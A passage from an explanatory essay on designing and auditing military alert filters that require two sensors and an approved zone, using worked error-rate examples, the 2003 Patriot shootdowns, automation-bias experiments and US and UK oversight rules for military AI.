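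Six soldiers went to the fence and reported nothing unusual. The head of the battalion's control room then closed the case without telling the battalion commander. This is close to how the strict rule works, because the alert from the fence was unconfirmed and went no further.

The control room treated the failed search and the footage as proof that nobody had crossed, but a failed search is only weak evidence of that. Suppose one fence alarm in 20 is real, and a patrol finds traces after half of all real crossings and never after a false alarm. If the patrol finds nothing, the chance of a real crossing drops from 5% to about 2.6%. The footage shouldn't change the chance at all, because it covered the wrong four minutes.

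Closing the case probably affected the next decision too. When the thermal device picked up a figure nearly three hours later, officers took him for a North Korean defecting south, as The Independent's *S. Korea military apologizes for defector's border crossing* (2022) also reports. An open record of a possible northward crossing would have given them a reason to consider that he was heading north.

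Officials believe the same man had come south over the border in November 2020. The Daum News editorial *Collapsed discipline* notes that the fence sensor failed that time. In 2022 the sensor worked, but he still got across because nobody acted on what it detected.

### Four ways to treat an unconfirmed alert

A designer can block the alert, lower its priority, make an exception for grave threats or change the rule while a sensor is down. The table compares these choices using the earlier example, in which two independent sensors each catch 90% of threats and 80% of threats fall inside the zone. In the last two rows, the radar is down for three days of the month.

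| Design | Real threats that a person sees, out of 100 | False alarms that a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocking | 65 | 5 |
| Graded priority | 95 | 1,090 |
| Hard blocking, with an exception for launchers | 68 | 54 |
| Hard blocking, radar down for three days | 58 | 4 |
| Declared degraded mode, radar down for three days | 66 | 54 |

Hard blocking is easy to implement and explain, and it may be reasonable where a missed threat does little harm. It is hard to justify near a base under rocket fire, because one sensor has already detected many of the threats it misses.

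Under graded priority, the commander still receives only the 70 best alerts. An analyst reviews the alerts that fail just one of the two tests. There are about 37 of these a day, and at two minutes each they take about 75 minutes. The software logs detections that fail both tests, because only about four of the nearly 19,000 are real. This design catches the most threats, provided the analyst can pass an urgent alert to the commander.

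An exception lets one sensor raise an alert alone if the threat is grave enough. Suppose the camera can do this for rocket launchers inside the zone. If half of all threats are launchers and a tenth of the camera's false alarms are labelled as launchers, the exception adds about four real alerts and 50 false ones a month. Extending it to camera-only detections outside the zone would add about 940 more false alarms to find one more launcher. Such an exception needs a narrow definition, because staff who want their alerts noticed will be tempted to describe every threat as grave.

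While one sensor is down, the degraded mode accepts a detection inside the zone from the other alone. In the example, the camera alone catches 90% of the threats in the zone, compared with 81% for the working pair. Destroying the radar therefore makes an alert more likely, which removes much of an attacker's reason for doing it. The attacker can still use the outage to wear staff down, because they then face about 17 false alarms a day. Destroying the camera may work better, because the radar can't tell a launcher from any other vehicle.

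Staff must know when the mode is on, because only about 13% of alerts in those three days are real, compared with 93% in normal operation. If the software switched to one sensor without notifying them, a commander would keep trusting alerts as much as before, even though most would be false.

Missile warning has an analogous procedure, although the system is much larger. According to Hayes, American units that warn of regional missile attacks must immediately report any change in capability expected to last more than two minutes, with its cause and estimated repair time. The Missile Warning Center then tells the forces in the region. Each unit rates itself by the worst of its sensors, processors and communications, so a unit with a perfect satellite but a broken link doesn't count as healthy. Strategic Command also wrote rules in advance for releasing reports if the main strategic processing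 sites fail completely. This is sensible, because people who design a fallback procedure during an attack will probably do it badly.

A sensor can also lose a threat it has already found. In October 2024, a Hezbollah drone dropped off Israel's radar, briefly reappeared and then hit a military training base, killing four people. Berman (2024) reports in *Hezbollah UAV that killed 4 dropped off radar, then briefly reappeared* that Israel planned to sound sirens over wider areas as a result. A drone flying at 150 km/h could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres two minutes after radar loses it, and of 314 after four. Wider warnings reach more of the people in danger, but they also send many more to shelters unnecessarily.

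### What "two sensors, approved zone" seems to prove

A commander may read more into an alert that passes both tests than the tests support. For example, the screen might show "CONFIRMED: two sensors, approved zone" when only the camera reported a launcher. Neither test shows who is in the truck or what they intend to do.

The wording can also lead the commander to count the zone twice. In the example, an alert that passes both tests has a 93% chance of being real, and that figure already includes the effect of the zone. A commander who starts from 93% and then takes the zone into account may multiply the odds by 16 again, which gives more than 99%. A better screen would show "camera: launcher; radar: vehicle; zone last checked 26 February" and leave out the word "confirmed".

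Human review is supposed to catch the remaining errors, but its value depends on what the reviewer can find out. In the example with correlated sensors, 65 real alerts and 55 false ones pass both tests each month. A reviewer who looks at the same picture and the same label might approve 95% of the real alerts and 90% of the false ones, which raises the share of real alerts only from 54% to 55%. A reviewer with separate information, such as a police report on who owns the truck, might approve only 20% of the false ones, which would raise the share to 85%, although the log would record both reviewers' approvals in the same way.

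### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot is a weapon, so a wrong classification can kill people within seconds, but the shootdowns are still the best-documented case of a crew trusting a military machine's wrong classification.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both of its crew, Kevin Main and David Williams. According to the board of inquiry findings that the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the stored description. The battery's crew also sent a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado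 did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power.

The crew therefore had two misleading indications that seemed to agree. The board found that the stored description was too broad because it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of those Iraq might have. The lack of a transponder reply was also weak evidence of an enemy, since a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

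On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White, after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a January 2005 report on Patriot's performance that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Trusting it made sense in a heavy missile attack, when nobody could check each track. But Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in a campaign with some 41,000 coalition flights. Even a system that classified 99.99% of those flights correctly would have mistaken about four of them for threats. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

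More human involvement would have helped the Tornado's crew only if the operators had had another source of information. A second person at the same screen would also have seen a missile symbol and no reply.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in 80 students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, 59% of responses were correct, compared with 97% among students who had no aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

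Professionals make similar mistakes. Mosier and colleagues (1998) put 25 airline pilots in a simulator that displayed a false engine-fire warning. The pilots who responded shut the engine down, and about two-thirds later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown. A commander should therefore be wary when a reviewer says afterwards that the picture "also looked wrong".

Reading mammograms is closer to the task of reviewing a drone's video. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. Experience reduced the influence of the suggestions but came nowhere near eliminating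 it.

Adding a colleague may not help much either. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, pairs were as likely as people working alone to overlook problems that the automated aid missed and to follow the aid when it was wrong. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they overlooked problems.

These experiments used planted errors, so their results may exaggerate the problem in ordinary work. A 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, mainly of healthcare research, estimated that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, a serious effect but much smaller than in the experiments. People can also distrust machines too much. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least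 experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. This tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so soldiers under fire might behave differently.

A good filter may even make reviewers worse at catching false alerts. If 93% of alerts are real, a reviewer who accepts every one will be right 93% of the time with little effort. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. A reviewer looking for false alerts has a similar task, since in the example one arrives only about once every six days.

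### Accepting one suggestion after another

Reports from 2026 suggest that something like this happens with Maven. According to GZERO Media, the army targeter who found himself repeatedly clicking "accept" could see little about why the software had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, relayed by a journalist, and it doesn't show how often he was wrong.

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI does not make lethal ones. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, notes that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the steps leading up to those decisions. A commander could meet Hegseth's description by approving every item on a list. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can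 authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

In the Chinese ship and Minab school cases, people also assumed that somebody or something else had done the checking. A label reading "two sensors, approved zone" could easily lead people to make the same assumption.

War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that militaries can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, using the same technology to strengthen the review. In the truck example, software could search automatically for contrary evidence and show the reviewer, for instance, that a convoy is scheduled to use the road that night.

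### Early warning and precautionary moves

Even an accurate alert can cause trouble if leaders respond before they understand it. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua, argues that leaders need less confidence to respond to a warning than to interpret it. They may raise readiness or send more surveillance because doing nothing seems riskier. The other side can mistake these moves for preparations to attack and respond with moves of its own. Leaders then have to interpret a situation that their own precautions have changed, and faster warning leaves them less time to do so. Phua acknowledges that his historical examples do not show that AI will cause such crises.

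Supporters of the combined rule can reasonably reply that it gives reviewers time to check each alert. In the example, one sensor would send an alert about every four minutes, while the full rule sends one about every ten hours. A reviewer could therefore spend an hour on each alert, call the police and look at older pictures. A commander who receives fewer and better alerts also has less reason to take precautions against events that never happened.

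The reply is right about workload, but a lighter workload doesn't give the reviewer more time once an attack has started. If a rocket crew needs two minutes to fire and the second sensor takes one minute to confirm the alert, the reviewer has only one minute left. Alerts also tend to arrive together, in bad weather or during a real attack, so the reviewer may get several in one hour even if the average is one every ten hours.

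Phua suggests asking whether others can see a response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments and whether it narrows later options. He does not recommend always waiting, since delay can be dangerous too. By these standards, quietly waking the guard on a single-sensor alert is a minor precaution, while sending armoured vehicles down the road is a bigger step that should usually wait for better evidence.

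Israeli commanders tried to make this distinction on the night before 7 October. The main instruction was to increase readiness without moving tanks or scrambling aircraft, to avoid provoking Hamas. But according to the Channel 12 report, they also did not carry out several quieter measures they had discussed, such as sending up drones to gather intelligence and adding an air-defence battery. Almost nothing changed on the ground before the rocket fire began.

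## Testing and auditing the rule

The error rates for the road near the base were made up. Staff who run a real system would have to measure its error rates, including how often the camera and the radar make the same mistake at once.

### Testing both sensors together

Suppose one team tests the camera, another tests the radar, and each finds a false-alarm rate of 1%. In a million empty observation windows, both sensors could give a false alarm together 10,000 times if their errors always coincide, 100 times if the errors are independent, or not at all. To measure the joint rate, testers have to run both sensors on the same ground at the same time.

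Tests also have to cover the conditions that cause trouble. In the earlier weather example, nearly all the joint false alarms came in the 5% of the month when the weather was bad. A test of 30,000 windows on fine days would have about an 81% chance of finding none. That result would be accurate for fine days, but the rate for the whole month is roughly 160 times higher than the fine-day rate. The test road should also have traffic and wind-blown trees to create clutter, and some trials should include people trying to fool both sensors.

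### How many windows are enough

If the joint false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint false alarms in n independent windows is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate, which is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers therefore need about 30,000 windows without a joint false alarm. If one occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so they need about 47,000 windows in total.

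This test is harsh. The independent sensors in the example have a joint false-alarm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, so they would fail it 19 times out of 20. A pair would need a true rate of about 1 in 285,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. A shorter test can still rule out a bad pair. A pair with a correlation of 0.1 would produce about three joint false alarms in 3,000 windows, so seeing none in that many windows would be strong evidence against a correlation that high.

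The windows must be independent, so consecutive video frames cannot count as separate windows. A camera that records 25 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 20 minutes, all showing the same trees in the same light. If false alarms come in bursts that average four seconds, or 100 frames, a false-alarm rate of 1% of frames means an average of three bursts in 20 minutes. A clean 20 minutes therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, a limit 100 times higher than 30,000 independent frames would give.

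Spreading the windows over different patches of ground adds little variety in weather if they are all recorded on the same day. The system in the example processes a million windows a month, so it gets through 30,000 in less than a day. If 5% of days are foggy and each day's weather is independent, testers need 59 days for a 95% chance of including at least one foggy day. It is quicker to watch the forecast and test when fog arrives, then report a separate limit for each kind of weather.

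The rule of three assumes that windows are sampled at random, so it doesn't limit how often an opponent could cause false alerts deliberately. Thirty thousand windows without a false alert don't show how the system would respond to a dummy launcher that had not yet been deployed.

### A test programme

Replaying recordings is the easiest way to start testing. Testers take the raw camera and radar data from the same hours, with the original clock times, and run them through the current software. They can repeat this after every update and try several matching distances in one afternoon. But if they fix a fault and then get a clean result on the same recordings, they know only that the fix works on those recordings, so they need to keep some data that the developers have never used. Replay also can't test cueing properly, because recorded footage can't show what the camera would have seen if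 it had turned to look at something new.

The next test uses seeded threats. A crew drives a truck with a mock launcher down the road at night, in rain and close to the zone's edge, and on other runs carries pipes instead. The staff on duty should not know when the runs will happen. If both sensors detect the launcher in 81 of 100 runs that carry it, the true detection rate probably lies between about 72% and 88%, provided the runs vary enough to count as independent. Adding artificial launchers to recordings costs less, but a model may respond to traces of the editing that a person wouldn't notice.

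After that, testers deliberately break the parts that both sensors share (fault injection) to find the common causes of failure that a correlation figure only summarises. They write down the correct response before each trial.

| Injected fault | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The radar's clock runs a minute slow | Software reports that the two clocks disagree |
| Both clocks run a minute slow | A comparison with an outside time source raises a fault |
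| The shared map shifts by 300 m | A metal reflector at a surveyed position appears in the wrong place, which raises a fault |
| One detection arrives twice | Software counts it once |
| The camera feed repeats old video | Software reports a frozen picture |
| The radar loses power | The screen shows that the system is in its degraded mode |

Detecting clock and map faults that affect both sensors requires a reference from outside the system. Fault injection shows whether the system copes with a fault, but testers need maintenance records to determine how often the fault occurs. They should also run these tests on separate equipment, since the false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 began as test data.

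The system can then run on live feeds without showing its alerts to anyone, while the base carries on with its existing procedures. Afterwards staff compare the alerts it would have sent with the results of those procedures. Live running exposes problems that don't show up in recordings, such as slow links and a queue for the steerable camera. It doesn't show how a commander will behave when the alerts start to arrive.

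### Sampling the alerts that the rule blocks

Once the rule is in use, someone has to keep reviewing the alerts it blocks. In the example with two independent sensors and a zone, it blocks nearly 20,000 alerts a month, 34 of them real. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would take 33 hours at two minutes each and would find fewer than two real threats on average. Sampling some groups of alerts more heavily works much better.

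| Blocked alerts | Number | Real threats | Sample | Real threats found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors, outside the zone | 111 | 16 | All | 16 |
| One sensor, inside the zone | 1,004 | 14 | Half | 7 |
| One sensor, outside the zone | 18,814 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

Staff need about 20 hours to review the first two rows, where they find 23 threats. To estimate the total in each group, they divide the number of threats found by the share of the group they sampled, so finding seven threats in half of the second group gives an estimate of 14.

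In the third row, a sample of 1,000 will usually contain no real threats, but there could still be as many as about 55 in the whole group. Lowering that limit to ten would take a sample of about 4,900 and more than 160 hours. Staff can build up the larger sample over several months if the threats and the software stay much the same.

A reviewer who looks only at the original picture may repeat the model's mistake. Reviewers should therefore wait a few days before checking the sample, until patrol reports or records of rocket fire can show what the truck was doing.

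Sampling also can't find a threat that neither sensor detected. The number of such threats can be estimated with a standard method that ecologists use to count animals. If the camera detects 90 threats, the radar detects 90, and both detect 81 of the same ones, the estimated total is 90 × 90 / 81, or 100. At least one sensor detected 99 of these, so an estimated one was missed by both. But the method assumes that the sensors' misses are independent. If the misses had a correlation of 0.5, the two sensors would jointly miss between five and six threats in 100, while the formula would estimate about 0.2. Records of surprise attacks are a better check, though there may be few of them.

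### Auditing the zone

The most direct check on a boundary is to have a second officer redraw it without seeing the first version, using only the stated purpose and current information. If the approved zone is a 2 km square and the second officer draws a same-sized square 300 metres further east, the two overlap on 3.4 of the 4.6 square kilometres they cover together, or 74%. The two strips where they differ matter more than the percentage, because discussing them will show what each officer assumed. The officers may still agree and both be wrong if they start from the same old map.

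The auditor also compares the zone with a recent image and with civilian records, such as school lists and business directories. This comparison might have revealed the school in Minab. "No change" is a poor way to record a building's use, since it may mean only that nobody checked.

Under the strict rule, no location is inside a valid zone once the approval automatically expires, so forgetting to renew it would block every alert from the road. The software should warn the commander before the approval expires and, if nobody renews it, stop applying the zone test instead of blocking everything. The commander would then receive about six alerts a day if the sensors were independent, or about 39 if their errors had a correlation of 0.1, which would be annoying enough to prompt a renewal.

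Each change to a zone should leave a permanent log entry with the old and new coordinates, the person who made the change, the time, the reason and the approval. An investigator can then establish which version of the zone was in force when the system blocked a particular alert. Before the commander signs a proposed boundary, staff can test it by running last month's detections through both versions and listing the alerts that would appear or disappear. They should tell the commander if, for example, moving a corner by 200 metres would have blocked alerts on four confirmed launchers.

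### What official rules require

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt, and fresh tests after changes to the software, but only for weapon systems.

The British rules reach further. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, applies to all defence projects that include AI. Several of its requirements match the programme above:

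- Developers must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a separate team uses the verification data.
- Testing must cover the whole range of conditions for which the system is approved, including the edges, and must demonstrate safe behaviour outside them.
- After an update, testers must check old behaviour as well as new.
- Staff must monitor performance in use, and where AI supports important or risky decisions, an expert should check its output.
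- All data that influences the AI's output must be under version control, which would seem to include a zone file.

The chapters on verification and assurance set no error rates and no test of whether two sensors fail together. A project could probably satisfy them by showing that the camera and the radar each perform excellently alone. The UK Ministry of Defence also describes the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that contracts do not yet include concrete terms for the duty to monitor a model and reassess it after changes. This matters for a bought-in model because the supplier may be the only one who knows that it has changed.

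The United States' broader Responsible AI principles do apply to surveillance software. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out these principles. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. One is Maven, which GAO describes as directing analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time, so it already does something close to sending alerts.

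A small central division is supposed to assess, test and monitor these systems to build trust in them. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The council where different parts of the department discuss problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

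GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their system in operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor it after deployment. Without monitoring, nobody would sample blocked alerts. But GAO selected the ten projects, so the results can't be generalised to all 378, and some projects were at an early stage, when an official might reasonably not know whether they would be monitored.

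Testing could still be happening despite the empty posts in the central office, because the services and agencies do most of the work themselves. The audit is better evidence that nobody at the centre is well placed to find out. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

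The Pentagon's independent office for operational testing is also short of staff. SimIS's *GAO* (2026), a company's summary of another audit, reports that cuts in 2025 left the office with more programmes than it could handle and without expertise in some areas of warfare. Its staff told GAO that the services could use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid operational testing.

### What the reconnaissance study recommends

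In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer white paper with the camp scenario, Anneken and colleagues recommend that the system report its own uncertainty, explain its results and suggest another sensor when it lacks information. The user must be able to override it at any time and remains the sole decision-maker. The system should log everything it shows the user and every action the user takes.

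One of the paper's examples would make a good seeded test. A submarine's camera sees a whaling boat, a type missing from the software's training data. The classifier gives 28% to "training ship", a class rated as fairly civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", a military class, so the software warns the officer that the result is inconclusive. A heat map shows that the harpoon on the bow made the boat look military. The officer zooms in, recognises the harpoon and dives to avoid a collision.

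The example produced a warning because the model's confidence was low. A model that scored the boat at 90% military would have given no warning, and overconfident models are common enough that testers should include unfamiliar objects in their tests and record how often the warning appears. The white paper can't be used to estimate that rate, because its scenarios are illustrations, its whaling boat image was specially chosen, and one of the two organisations behind it makes the sensors.

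Its logging recommendation also needs to cover alerts that never reached the screen. A record of what the system showed and what the user clicked is useful for investigating a bad decision, but an auditor of the two-sensor and zone rule most needs the blocked alerts, each with the separate result from each sensor and the test that blocked it.

### Testing during a war

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a January 2026 speech that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His argument has some merit. A base under rocket fire can't wait 59 days for fog, and a better filter is no help if it arrives after the attack. The enemy also changes before a long test programme can finish. CSIS points out that a model can pass its tests and fail six months later because its surroundings or its opponents have changed.

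But that last point also supports frequent small tests, and most of the programme doesn't delay alerts. Replay and sampling happen afterwards, and a trial run on live feeds doesn't change existing procedures. One day's recordings in the example contain about 33,000 windows, enough to tell independent sensors (about three joint false alarms) from a pair with a correlation of 0.1 (about 36), at least in that day's weather. One person could review all 36 in just over an hour, and slowing a clock and shifting a map on a test bench might take another afternoon.

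A commander in a hurry also needs a less demanding standard than 1 in 10,000. JSP 936 accepts the argument that an AI system poses no greater risk than the people or technology it replaces. For the road, that means comparing the rule with a tired guard watching two screens. If the rule finds more launchers than the guard in a week of live trials, it is sensible to use it while testing continues and to keep sending the blocked alerts to an analyst.

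*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), written for American defence projects, tries to combine speed and rigour by collecting evidence under explicit claims. One claim might be that the sensor pair raises fewer than one joint false alarm per 1,000 windows in rain. The next unit to use the system can see which claims lack evidence and start with those instead of repeating every test.

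After-action records are another easy source of data. An article in The Cove proposes that after each strike based on an AI recommendation, units record the model, its confidence, the checks staff made and any doubts about the training data, so that a higher headquarters can combine the results. The same form would suit alerts. The article also raises the question of whether updating or replacing the model, which could happen several times in one deployment, should require a new legal review.

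### Testing in secret

Secrecy restricts who can check the results more than it prevents testing. An armed force has good reasons not to publish its zones or the weather in which its radar fails, since an opponent would use both. An ally may also refuse to reveal how it trained a model, but testers don't need that information to measure joint errors. They can give two secret models matching recordings and count how often both answers are wrong.

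A separate team with the right clearances can see the rest. It should not report to the people who built the system or to the commander whose zone it is auditing. It also needs enough staff to do the work, so the American vacancies matter. The armed force could still tell the public how many windows the team tested, in which broad conditions, when it last reviewed the zones and how many recommendations remain open, since none of that would help a rocket crew.

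Outsiders would have to take those statements largely on trust, but the armed force could give them one firm check by publishing a cryptographic hash of its zone log each month. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the log, and it doesn't reveal where the zones are. An inquiry that later obtained the log could recompute the hash and find out whether anyone had moved a boundary after the event.
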